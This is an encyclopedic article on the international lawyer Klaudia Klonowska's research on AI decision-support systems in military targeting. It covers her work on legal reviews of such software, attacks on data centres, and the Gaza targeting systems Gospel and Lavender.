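# Klaudia Klonowska on AI Decision-Support Systems in Military Targeting and the Law of War

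## Klonowska's career and the law of targeting she studies

Klaudia Klonowska is an international lawyer who studies how the law of war applies to military software that uses artificial intelligence (AI). She focuses mainly on programs that sort through satellite images or social media posts, pick out a possible target and pass it to a person, who decides whether to strike. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, places duties on the people who plan and order attacks. Klonowska examines what happens to those duties when a commander relies largely on a program's output to understand the battlefield.

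### Career

Klonowska earned a bachelor's degree at Amsterdam University College and a master's in international technology law at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. She then worked for Amnesty International, on exports of surveillance technology, and for The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank. She joined the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, as a junior researcher on 1 September 2020, according to the institute's *Klaudia Klonowska joins the DILEMA Team* (2020). The DILEMA project (Designing International Law and Ethics into Military Artificial Intelligence) was funded by the Dutch Research Council. Klonowska credits its leader, Bérénice Boutin, with noticing that legal research had neglected decision-support software.

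Her doctorate came out of that project. She defended her thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), at the University of Amsterdam on 18 March 2026. "Techno-legal tinkering" is her term for continually modifying and retraining AI models in a way that also shapes legal norms. The thesis combines legal analysis with sixteen interviews she held between January 2022 and August 2024 with American and Dutch practitioners and NATO staff. She names half of the interviewees, including the commander of Task Force 59, a US Navy unit that experiments with AI. She also did research at West Point, the US Military Academy, from March to May 2024. She cites Gaza and Ukraine as places where such software already affects whom armies attack, but her list of interviewees includes nobody from the Israeli or Ukrainian forces, so her first-hand evidence about daily practice is limited to American, Dutch and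 NATO practice.

Klonowska now holds a postdoctoral post at Sciences Po in Paris and coordinates the Digital Justice Clinic there. The Asser Institute's current profile of her, *Klaudia Klonowska LL.M*, also lists her as an associate fellow of the institute. She is also managing director of a project to write a manual on how international law applies to AI in warfare, which the law professors Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts lead from the Lieber Institute at West Point. According to the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, drafting began on 15 January 2025 and should run into 2027.

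The manual is meant to guide commanders and legal advisers. It will not bind states as a treaty does, so its influence will depend on whether armed forces find its interpretation of the law convincing. Partner institutions have held workshops on AI at sea, cyber operations, nuclear and chemical materials, and state responsibility, and one workshop in May 2025 included AI companies. Most of the partners are American or European universities and military colleges, though the National University of Singapore is an exception. Governments of other countries may give the manual less weight, but the institute plans to consult state representatives.

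### Early research at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies

Klonowska's early reports dealt with robots, autonomous weapons and military planning, and discussed drones only as an example.

The paper most relevant to her later work is *Governing autonomous weapon systems* (2020), which she wrote with Chavannes and Sweijs about weapons that choose their own targets. International talks had stalled over "meaningful human control", a phrase that states interpreted differently. The three collected the available proposals, which ranged from a total ban to civil liability for harm and an "ethical governor", an algorithm that would block unlawful attacks. They sorted these by the stage at which each would apply, from production to battlefield use, and discussed them with about twenty experts at a workshop in late 2019. They concluded that states should clarify and enforce existing law before writing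 more.

HCSS's *New paper*, the notice that announced the study on 3 February 2020, said more bluntly that the current regime was sufficient but needed strengthening. The paper is less certain. It says it is unclear whether and how autonomous weapons can comply with the principles of IHL, and it finds no settled answer to who is accountable for a wrongful attack. HCSS seems to use "sufficient" to mean only that relevant rules exist, even if it is unclear how to apply them.

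Two passages in the paper anticipate Klonowska's later subject. One raises the question of whether a state's legal review of new weapons should also cover unarmed technology that assists targeting, which she later took up on her own. The other concerns small civilian drones, which can serve as weapons when fitted with software, such as facial recognition, that has been adapted to identify targets. Export controls work poorly here because the drone and the software can cross borders separately and each has civilian uses. The paper has three authors, so neither idea can be credited to her alone.

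Klonowska also co-wrote *Robotic and Autonomous Systems in a Military Context* (2021) with Rademaker, Arkhipov-Goyal and ten others. The volume closed a two-year HCSS project and collects five papers on the military usefulness, ethics, law and introduction of such systems, and on the cooperation they require. More than 200 people took part in the project's expert sessions. According to HCSS's *Capstone Report*, the project also aimed for a more nuanced public debate than talk of "killer robots" allows.

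*Behavior-Oriented Operations in the Military Context* (Klonowska and Bekkers, 2021), another report from this period, is mostly not about weapons. The Dutch army commissioned it to study how armed forces can understand and influence what people do. It contrasts operations that aim to shape behaviour with operations that aim to destroy an enemy's key capabilities. Klonowska and Bekkers found that Dutch planners tended to sideline the first kind or treat it as a separate specialism. They argued that it belongs at the centre of planning, since force that ignores people's reactions can undermine a mission in the long run. The report offers strategic advice and does not set out to interpret the law. The project also included building an experimental dashboard, a screen that brings many kinds of data together. This shows an early interest in how soldiers come to know their surroundings, and dashboards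 later became the subject of a chapter in Klonowska's thesis.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to filter, analyse or recommend information for a human decision, such as which target to attack. It produces information, such as a mark on a map, a ranked list or a suggested munition, and a person must act on that information before an attack happens. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. After more than a decade of talks, states still have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, according to *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

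Computers have helped officers make decisions for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed using a fixed formula, so the same input always yields the same answer. A machine-learning system instead extracts patterns from large amounts of data, and even its developers may struggle to trace how it got from an input to an output. The three researchers keep the word "support" only because it is common. The word implies that the software strengthens human judgement, but they see many cases in which the software seems to weaken it. Klonowska commented on drafts of their report, so their agreement with her on such points is not wholly independent.

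The line between decision support and autonomous weapons blurs when armed forces connect several programs. Staff identify, analyse, track, vet and approve a target, and software can assist with each step. For example, one program might detect vehicles in aerial images, a second link those vehicles to a building, a third rank the building against other possible targets, and a fourth propose a weapon. Each program on its own is decision support. But if each program's output feeds into the next, a person may enter only at the end, to approve a target that software has found, described and ranked. An early mistake also passes down the chain, and may look like an established fact by the time that person sees it. If the army then connected the chain to an armed drone and removed the approval step, the whole system would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, although no single program had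 changed.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, make this point about the systems that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. They argue that software that identifies, selects and nominates targets can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. A fair reply is that the law can require a person who can still say no to check the target, whereas an autonomous weapon leaves no such person at the moment of attack. The strength of that reply depends on how much time and information the person has.

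Recent reports suggest that the time for checking targets can be short. According to *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026), AI-assisted systems reportedly helped US forces identify, locate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people work on targets at once, and some of the work may have started earlier, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a particular target. But a list of 1,000 targets in a day leaves much less time for careful checking than a list of ten would.

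### The rules of targeting in one example

No treaty deals specifically with AI-DSS, so the general rules of targeting apply. The main ones are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it. Customary law, which arises from what states generally do and accept as law, still binds them to the core of these rules.

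In a hypothetical case, an army is fighting near a town, and its software flags a warehouse as a weapons store because lorries arrive there at night and the phones of two known fighters have been nearby. An analyst checks the flag, and a lawyer advises the commander, who decides whether to attack.

**Distinction** is the rule that attacks may be directed only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Under the Protocol, a building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. A warehouse full of rockets would normally meet both conditions. A bakery that also receives lorries at night would not, and it remains a civilian object however high the program ranks it.

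**Precautions in attack** are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm. The analyst's check matters because even software that sounds accurate can flag more harmless buildings than weapons stores. Suppose the software scans 10,000 buildings, 50 of which hold weapons. If it finds 90 per cent of the weapons stores and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other buildings, it produces 45 correct flags and about 100 false ones.

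The analyst therefore needs evidence from a different source, since looking again at the same lorries adds little. A drone is available, and its footage shows men in uniform unloading long crates. It also shows a row of flats next door, with families at home in the evening. The army's duty of precaution now extends to how it attacks. It must consider a smaller bomb or a different hour, warn civilians if circumstances permit, and call off the strike if the warehouse turns out not to be a military objective.

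**Proportionality** forbids an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The lawyer helps the commander apply this rule. The expected harm includes harm from the bomb itself and from the foreseeable explosion of any rockets stored in the flats. The military advantage is greater if the enemy will probably fire those rockets tomorrow than if they are rusting and unusable. The treaty contains no formula for weighing rockets against lives. Software can estimate how many people are likely to be in the flats at three in the morning, but the commander must still judge whether the expected harm is excessive.

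Suppose the commander orders the strike and the crates turn out to have held irrigation pipes. The **reasonable commander standard** compares the decision with what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg applied a similar idea to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated northern Norway because he feared a Soviet advance that never came. The judges acquitted him on that charge because the danger had looked real at the time. In *Galić* (2003), a case about the siege of Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected.

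Under that test, the strike on the irrigation pipes may well have been lawful, because the commander had a flag from the software, independent footage and legal advice, all of which supported the strike. The answer would change if the drone had been free and nobody had sent it, since the commander would then have acted on the flag alone when a feasible check was available. The answer is less clear if the software's developers knew that about two in three of its flags were false and the commander had never asked. The 1977 text requires everything feasible to verify a target, but it does not specify whether that includes finding out how often the program is wrong.

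## Which technologies count as part of warfare: weapons reviews and data centres

A commander in the middle of a battle can rarely measure how often a targeting program is wrong, but the defence ministry that bought it could have done so months earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check the legality of new weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether this requirement also covers software that only advises, and Klonowska argues that it often does.

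### What Article 36 requires

A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine for itself whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Some governments that negotiated the Protocol wanted a special international mechanism to do this instead, but the idea won little support, according to Goussac and Liivoja's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025).

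The treaty prescribes no procedure for the review. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) explains that a standing committee or a single official can carry it out, as long as the reviewer knows the law and understands the technology well enough. The reviewer checks whether a specific rule bans the item, then whether general rules restrict it, and considers its normal or expected use rather than every possible misuse. A state that buys equipment abroad cannot rely on the seller's assurances or on another state's review.

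A review can end in approval, refusal or approval with conditions. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed in good weather but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist that limits its use to the conditions in which it works.

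The rule binds the more than 170 states that are parties to the Protocol, but the Protocol does not define "weapon, means or method of warfare". "Weapon" is the easiest term to interpret, since states generally use it for things intended to injure people or damage objects. An older reading takes "means and methods" together, as the design of a weapon and the way soldiers use it, which excludes a program that puts marks on a map. In 2003 Justin McClelland, an officer who reviewed weapons for the British forces, proposed a wider definition of means of warfare that includes equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Whether an AI-DSS fits this definition depends largely on the meaning of "direct", because a person acts between the program's output and the explosion.

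### Klonowska's argument and her test

Klonowska's article on this problem came out as a preprint in April 2021, according to the Asser Institute's *New publication on Article 36 and AI Decision-Support Systems* (2021). The final version, *Article 36* (2022), is a chapter in the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*. She restated the case in January 2022 on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), where Klonowska spells out some of the steps more plainly. The argument runs roughly as follows:

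1. The treaty leaves "weapon, means or method of warfare" undefined. Its drafters did this on purpose, so that states could not avoid review by inventing equipment that fits no existing definition.
2. States and experts have since applied the phrase to things that are not weapons in the ordinary sense, such as mine-clearing vehicles and some cyber tools.
3. An AI-DSS affects whom and what an army attacks, even when a person gives the order. Klonowska calls this the "co-production of hostilities", meaning that the people could not have achieved the same result without the software.
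4. The need for a review should therefore depend on the part an item plays in the fighting, and some AI-DSS play a large enough part.

The last step is the hardest to defend. Weather forecasts and staff training also affect what an army attacks, and nobody submits them for legal review. Klonowska needs a way to stop the category from swallowing everything, and she offers four criteria, which she derives from the way states have understood the treaty's terms. An item needs a review if it meets all of them:

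- **It poses a challenge to the application of IHL.** Using it could make rules such as distinction harder to follow.
- **It is integral to military decision-making.** Staff depend on it when they make important choices.
- **It has a significant impact on military operations.** Forces act differently because they have it.
- **It contributes to critical offensive capabilities.** It helps an army to attack.

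The program that flagged the warehouse in the earlier example produced mostly false flags, and those errors threaten distinction. The staff build their target list from the flags. The program lets the army strike more buildings than its analysts could have found alone, and its flags lead to attacks. A target recommender like this clearly needs a review. The reviewer could measure the error rate and forbid any strike that rests on a flag alone.

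It is less clear whether a general intelligence database needs review. Such a database might store reports on people, vehicles and places, and return whatever an analyst searches for. Officers may depend on it every day, but it serves embassy security as much as air raids, and it leaves interpretation to the analyst. In the blog post, Klonowska asks whether an item only displays information, as a video feed does, or processes it into something to act on, as target recognition software does. A plain search tool is closer to the video feed and probably needs no review. If the supplier adds a feature that ranks people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, the database becomes a target recommender and probably does need review.

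A logistics tool that predicts when lorries will need spare parts should fall outside the test. It may well affect the outcome of a campaign, but it raises few questions about distinction or proportionality, and its link to any particular attack is remote. It is less clear whether the test covers a tool that allocates missiles to units before an offensive.

These cases show how much the test leaves to judgement, since "significant" and "critical" have no fixed threshold. The IHL criterion is also slightly circular. In the blog version, the criterion is whether the item's intended use could violate the law, which is close to what the review is supposed to find out. A quick screening before a full review would solve this problem, and Buchan accepts that a review at the study stage can be less intensive than later ones.

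The word "offensive" causes a different problem, because it seems to exclude software that picks targets for air defence. The test in the blog post avoids this problem because it is whether the item is for use in the conduct of hostilities. That wording fits the Protocol better, since the Protocol's definition of an attack covers violence in both offence and defence.

### "Technologies of warfare"

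Lawyers and diplomats habitually call the Article 36 check a "weapons review", and Klonowska thinks the name leads them to overlook the rest of the clause. In the blog post, she asks them to speak of "technologies of warfare", a term the ICRC also uses. The term would cover decision aids and even biomedical methods of improving soldiers' abilities. A new name cannot expand a treaty obligation, but it could affect which purchases a ministry thinks of sending to its lawyers.

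Klonowska's main precedent is cyber warfare. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, calls for legal review of "cyber means of warfare", and she reports that many states have adopted this approach. Malicious code does not resemble a conventional weapon and may cause damage only through a chain of effects. She excludes cyber espionage, which passively collects information, but includes tools that use that information to cause active disruption. By analogy, software that matches faces in drone footage against a list of suspected terrorists would need review if soldiers used the matches to choose targets, while a drone camera that only shows a street would not.

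The analogy is weaker than it first appears, because code that shuts down a power station causes the damage itself once someone launches it, while face-matching software produces information, as espionage does, and a person then decides whether to cause damage. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (Vestner and Borgesano, 2025) also recommends cyber reviews as a model for AI, but the cyber weapons it would review are those that can inflict harm and destruction. Software that recommends targets meets that standard only if harm done by people acting on its output counts.

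Klonowska answers that the human step may add little. She points to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and to de-skilling, the loss of abilities that people no longer practise. The software comes close to causing the attack if staff approve nearly every match, but it looks more like an ordinary source of intelligence if they check the matches and reject half. The cyber precedent therefore supports her argument best for programs that people already rely on heavily, and a reviewer may not know how heavily people will rely on a program still in development.

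She returned to equipment that is not a weapon in *Deep Sensing, the New Military AI*, a post written with Sofie van der Maarel, who teaches military ethics at the Netherlands Defence Academy. Klonowska and van der Maarel (2025) examine "deep sensing", a phrase the US Army uses for collecting information far beyond the front line. They discuss HADES, which puts sensors on high-flying business jets, and TITAN, a ground station that combines data from space, aircraft and the ground. A group of companies led by the software firm Palantir is building TITAN.

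The two researchers argue that the word "sensing" makes such systems sound neutral and hides how far they rely on AI. No staff could read that much data in time, so software has to filter it, fill gaps and suggest what matters. HADES project members have said they want to develop "patterns of life for target development", which goes well beyond taking pictures. Klonowska and van der Maarel conclude that lawyers should examine these projects as military AI and consider the speed of decisions, the army's growing dependence on contractors and the choice of whom to watch. Their evidence comes mostly from official statements and marketing, so it shows more about what the army and its suppliers intend than about how the systems perform. The post shows why the line between collecting and acting on information is hard to apply to a product that does both, though it does not mention Article 36.

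### Objections and state practice

Recent scholarship tends to support Klonowska's conclusion, although a sceptic can fairly say that "means of warfare" must be narrower than "whatever helps an army to fight". Buchan applies McClelland's definition to two Israeli systems, Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants, and Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets. In Buchan's view, both count as means of warfare because they help staff identify enemy forces and structures, even though people make the final decision. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not count.

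Buchan reads Klonowska as basing her conclusion on a different term, since she holds that an AI-DSS is at least a *method* of warfare. Buchan uses that term only for general ways of using weapons, such as high-altitude bombing or drone swarms. It seems easier to call a program a means of warfare, because it is a piece of equipment.

Goussac and Liivoja care less about the label. They observe that only some military uses of AI fit the treaty's categories, and they warn that an overly legalistic approach could waste a useful safeguard. They favour asking what the software does, whether international law regulates that function, and whether the armed force can comply with the law when using it. A government could then review a target recommender without conceding that the treaty obliges it to. This approach would also cover more than Klonowska's test does. For example, a surveillance program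 could qualify for review simply because it affects privacy.

Reviewing a wider category of technologies means more work, and few states have many reviewers. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. AI makes each review harder because its workings are opaque and its training data may be incomplete or biased. Human Rights Watch (2026) warned governments in Geneva that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they test it, and lawyers have little to review without test results.

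Klonowska's four criteria exclude much routine software, but an army may still own dozens of programs that meet them. It could conduct fewer reviews by assessing connected programs together. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as one weapon system because nothing interrupts the chain from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. A chain that ends with a human decision is not a weapon in that sense, but a joint review would be just as reasonable, since it could catch errors that one program passes to the next.

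The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the Protocol, although China, Russia, Britain and France have. This gap is harder to fix. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Its policy covers "weapons or weapon systems", so a recommender bought as separate software could escape review. Israel says Article 36 does not bind it, but calls legal reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means.

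Vestner and Borgesano find scholars divided on whether customary law requires weapons reviews. The ICRC and Buchan also derive a requirement from the duty of every party to the Geneva Conventions to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. Buchan thinks this duty requires a state to check new equipment before fielding it, but only for compliance with IHL and not at the earlier stages that Article 36 covers. Such a check would provide most of what Klonowska wants from a review, but it is a lot to derive from a very general duty.

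Buchan, Goussac and Liivoja, and Vestner and Borgesano do not name any state that has reviewed an AI-DSS under Article 36. Some states may have done so privately, since governments usually keep reviews secret. The public examples concern only related technologies. The Netherlands and Switzerland said in 2017 that a review of a missile system should include a targeting sensor bought as part of it, but they also said that what counts as a means of warfare, apart from weapons, is "up for debate". Germany reviews cyber tools alongside the planning of operations.

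Even a state that fully adopted Klonowska's test might approve the software that worries her. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass an Article 36 review, because the main trouble lies in how forces use them and in the speed and volume of targets they generate. This seriously limits what a review can achieve, but speed and volume are often part of a system's expected use, so a reviewer can consider them. Buchan would have reviewers warn commanders of the specific risks and require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack, though such conditions help only if commanders follow them.

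### When an enemy may attack the servers

In March 2026 Klonowska took up the separate question of when an enemy may attack the computers behind military AI. Her answer does not depend on her reading of Article 36, which concerns what a state must check among its own equipment. The law on attacks can allow an opponent to destroy things that no weapons reviewer would see, such as a bridge or a power station.

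On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Soon afterwards, a strike damaged a third in Bahrain, possibly when a drone landed nearby. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and the centres there were still not working normally ten days later. Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, one of the leaders of the Lieber manual, wrote *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* for Just Security (The Intercept, 2026).

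A data centre is a civilian object unless it meets the same two conditions as the warehouse, contribution and advantage. Klonowska and Schmitt consider the first condition fairly easy to meet. Storing intelligence or running military AI is enough, but keeping personnel files on civilian park rangers is not. The particular building must serve the armed forces or be certain to do so later, so Amazon's contract with the Pentagon is not sufficient on its own.

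They place more weight on the advantage, which must be concrete and not speculative. Destroying a data centre that once helped to train a language model offers no such advantage if the centre no longer does military work. In their view, backups elsewhere reduce the advantage but do not remove it. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), likewise holds that the assessment must not depend on backups.

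Klonowska and Schmitt's treatment of the advantage condition is open to challenge, because the condition rules out fewer targets than they suggest. They write that any reliance on the Gulf centres by US or other forces for operations in the region would satisfy it. Yet if other centres take over within seconds, the attacker may gain almost nothing. Klonowska and Schmitt deal with that under proportionality, where a small gain can justify only a little civilian harm.

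Many data centres serve soldiers and civilians at once. Suppose a building holds 1,000 servers, of which 50 run military software and 950 serve banks, shops and clinics. Lawyers broadly agree that the whole building is then a military objective, but they disagree about the 950 civilian servers:

- **The view of the United States and Israel** is that the civilian servers do not count separately when the attacker weighs civilian harm or looks for ways to reduce it, at least if it cannot hit one part of the building without damaging the rest.
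- **The ICRC's view** is that the attacker must weigh the damage to any servers it can identify as purely civilian. It must also take feasible steps to spare them, for example by disabling the military servers with a cyber operation.

The Intercept presented it as a general legal rule that an attacker must, where possible, hit only the military part of a data centre. Klonowska and Schmitt present this duty as part of the ICRC's view. Whether or not one accepts that view, the attacker must consider people in the building, civilian property nearby and foreseeable indirect harm. A patient's death after a clinic loses a vital service would count, but trouble with a banking app would not unless it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger.

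SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, says data centres should never be lawful targets, but current law does not go that far. According to a later Just Security primer, a facility is not immune just because it serves civilians, nor is it a target just because it has some military link, however remote.

Armed forces that use a data centre must also take feasible steps to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt describe several ways to do this. A state can build its own military centres, as South Korea did. A North Korean attack on South Korea's defence data centre in 2017 left civilian services unharmed. A state can also rent commercial capacity that is physically separate, such as the self-contained units Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If it must share a building, it can avoid one that holds health or banking data.

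What counts as "feasible" can be disputed, because the term allows for military needs. Israel maintains that commercial clouds give it computing power that state-owned centres cannot. UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty requires strict physical separation.

Klonowska and Schmitt do not reach a conclusion about the strikes because the public record lacks the facts needed to judge them. Nobody outside the armed forces and companies involved seems to know whether any military was using these centres. The United States normally requires contractors to keep its data on American soil or on its own bases, so Klonowska and Schmitt doubt that the centres held its most sensitive material. They think it more plausible that forces used the centres to run AI close to the fighting, where delays in sending data matter. It is also unclear what Iran knew before the strikes and what civilian harm it could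 have foreseen.

Klonowska and Schmitt say the strikes were unlawful attacks on civilian objects if no armed force was using the centres or was almost certain to use them. Iranian state television said the aim was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. Klonowska and Schmitt reply that an attacker has to establish that role before it attacks.

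## Human judgement and the role of engineers: AI targeting in Gaza

An attacker has to establish what a target is, and in Gaza the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used AI-DSS to help do this for both buildings and people. Klonowska argues that lawyers who study these systems look closely at the officer who approves a strike but overlook the engineers who shaped the information on that officer's screen.

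### What is known about the Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel mainly proposes places to attack, such as tunnels and rocket launchers. Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Much of the public detail comes from a Washington Post investigation in late 2024, which the NZ Herald republished. The Post's reporters interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of whom spoke anonymously.

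By their account, the Gospel draws on hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media. An analyst checks each recommendation, and if it passes, a senior officer adds it to a "target bank". Lavender raises a person's score for sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, for changing address or phone number often, or for appearing in Hamas files. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day.

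The most serious allegations appeared in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, which reported that Lavender had marked 37,000 people at its peak. Utrecht University says the report is based on the testimony of six intelligence officers. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target. Longreads (2024), which published an extract, says this was mainly to check that the target was male. Fortune (2024) says Israeli intelligence reportedly knew the system was only 90 per cent accurate.

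Nover reported in *Israel's lethal AI* that the IDF did not deny that Lavender exists. The IDF told the Post that its tools had reduced harm to civilians and made a "human-led process" more accurate. An intelligence official said an officer must sign off on every recommendation.

Fortune could not verify the officers' claims, and by June 2024 the IDF had not said how long its reviews took. The Post's sources said that checking a target could take from three minutes to five hours. Both accounts may be true of different units, weeks or stages of approval, but the typical review time matters a great deal. One person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 1,850 hours at three minutes each.

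The Post also reported that the IDF had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any confirmation. It is still unclear how many attacks began with either system, or how many civilians died because of a false match.

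### The 2024 survey of experts

In a post for the Lieber Institute's *Israel-Hamas 2024 Symposium* (2024), Klonowska sorts the expert reaction by the question each commentator starts from. Some ask whether people met their legal duties, with or without AI. Others ask what the software changes, for example whether it interfered with precautions or added to civilian harm. She thinks both questions matter but wants more work on the software's effects, based on evidence from actual wars.

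The disagreement over human conduct is largely about whether people have enough time to examine a target. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, and Gal Dahan argue that the software performs only the first step of intelligence gathering. They say operational, legal and intelligence authorities then examine and approve the target separately, which is when the army takes its precautions. Dorsey and Bo, who wrote about these systems at greater length in 2025, hold that nobody can take the required precautions without time to look closely at a target, whether or not software proposed it.

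Mimran and Dahan describe how the procedure should work, while Dorsey and Bo ask whether anyone had time to follow it. Separate approvals protect civilians only if each approver has time and looks at different evidence. The Post's reporting supports Dorsey and Bo on this point. A former senior official said that reports to commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, so a commander could not have known which recommendations needed closer checking.

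In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), Mimran, Dahan, Magda Pacholska and Lena Trabucco write that commanders must authorise every target and may disregard the Gospel, but acknowledge that automation bias is hard to avoid in heavy fighting. They also call the Gospel a means of warfare that should undergo legal review, which supports Klonowska's reading of Article 36.

Among the experts who start from the technology, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic argue that systems built for speed and scale will always make restraint difficult. Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds warn that a small error in one algorithm can skew the next one in a chain. Klonowska adds that when recommendations arrive quickly and in large numbers, ignoring one starts to feel dangerous.

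Several experts, including Dorsey and Bo, appear under both of her categories, so the categories describe different questions more than rival camps. The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy. More time should help officers who are rushing, but if the software has learned the wrong criteria for who is a militant, an officer could study its output for an hour without noticing the error.

### The choices engineers make

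Almost all the commentary that Klonowska reviewed leaves out the people who build the software. She says one obvious reason is that the law of war gives duties to people in military positions. She also blames the habit of calling AI a "black box". The phrase suggests that nobody can know what happens inside a program, so people stop asking who decided how it should work. Engineers choose the type of model, select and label its training data, and judge whether its test results are acceptable. Engineers probably keep making these decisions during a war if the army is still updating the system.

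Her first example is the label "Hamas operative". A system such as Lavender needs data about people someone has already labelled as operatives to learn how operatives live. Hamas has governed Gaza as well as fighting there, so the label could cover a rocket crew, a tax clerk or a civil defence rescue worker. An army may attack the rocket crew. The clerk is a civilian unless directly taking part in the fighting, and the law gives civil defence workers special protection.

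Fortune reported that Lavender's training data included some civil defence workers. Rescue workers travel to bombed buildings and call each other constantly during raids. If those in the data were marked as operatives, the system would have learned to treat these habits as signs of militancy. It would then have given higher scores to other rescuers with the same habits, although nobody had decided that rescuers were lawful targets.

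The second example is the decision that 90 per cent accuracy in testing is good enough. Klonowska points out that this seemingly technical judgement has serious legal consequences. If one in ten people on a list of 37,000 is there by mistake, 3,700 people are wrongly listed. An army might accept that rate if each name only starts an investigation, but it would be very hard to defend if the person is bombed after a 20-second check.

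The two examples are connected, because engineers usually measure accuracy against labels. Suppose they check 100 people the system has flagged, and the records label 90 of them as operatives. They would report 90 per cent accuracy. But if 20 of those 90 are wrongly labelled clerks and rescuers, the army could lawfully target only 70 of the 100 as fighters. A commander who sees only the 90 per cent figure cannot know this.

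A peacetime test result may also not hold in war. Frequent changes of address reportedly raised a person's Lavender score, and bombing forces civilians to move repeatedly.

The public reports do not establish who made these decisions. Engineers may have made them alone, or senior officers may have chosen the labels or accepted the 90 per cent figure. Klonowska's argument requires only that someone made these choices before any commander saw a target, and that lawyers have given these choices little attention.

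The Post also reported an example that fits her argument well. A soldier's unit had to estimate how many civilians were still living in an area of northern Gaza where the army planned to bomb about 50 buildings. The analysts took the number of phones connecting to a nearby tower as the number of people present, and divided it by the number who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the program showed a green light for a building, and the case could then go to a commander for a decision. The soldier objected that the formula missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out.

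In a district of 1,000 residents, 250 connected phones would produce a green light. If half the people there had no working phone, 500 people would be present. Whoever wrote the formula therefore affected both the army's precautions and its judgement of proportionality, probably without seeing the buildings.

One of the Post's sources said that by October 2023 engineering and technical staff made up 60 per cent of Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit behind these systems, twice their share a decade earlier. The unit had meanwhile cut Arabic specialists. An internal audit found that some of its language software misunderstood slang, the kind of mistake an Arabic specialist might have caught.

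### How software and law define a suspect together

The law does not define "Hamas operative" precisely enough for engineers to copy the definition into software. In *The Techno-Legal Co-production of Terrorist Suspects*, Anwar and Klonowska (2025) examine what happens when vague legal categories are applied using software that looks for patterns. They use "co-production", a term from the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, to mean that law and technology shape each other. The law leaves room for interpretation, data analysts interpret it using whatever they can measure, and their measurements come to define the legal category in practice.

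Their military case is Skynet, a programme of the US National Security Agency that searched for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. Analysts trained an algorithm on the phone records of known couriers. The records included who called whom, when and from where, but not recordings of the conversations. The algorithm learned to look for people who travelled often, switched off their phones or visited airports. Leaked slides show that the analysts kept adjusting it until the people at the top of its list looked right to them.

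That last step best illustrates the argument. No statute or treaty defines a courier by how often their phone is switched off. The analysts began with an idea of what a suspect looked like, adjusted the algorithm until its output matched that idea, and then treated the output as evidence.

Anwar and Klonowska argue that the law made this easier. They discuss the "continuous combat function", a term the ICRC introduced in 2009 for members of armed groups who fight on a lasting basis and whom an army may therefore attack at any time. The ICRC gave no clear criteria for recognising such a person, so phone patterns can serve as criteria instead. American policy also allowed strikes on people whose full names were unknown, as long as officials had used all reasonable means to identify them.

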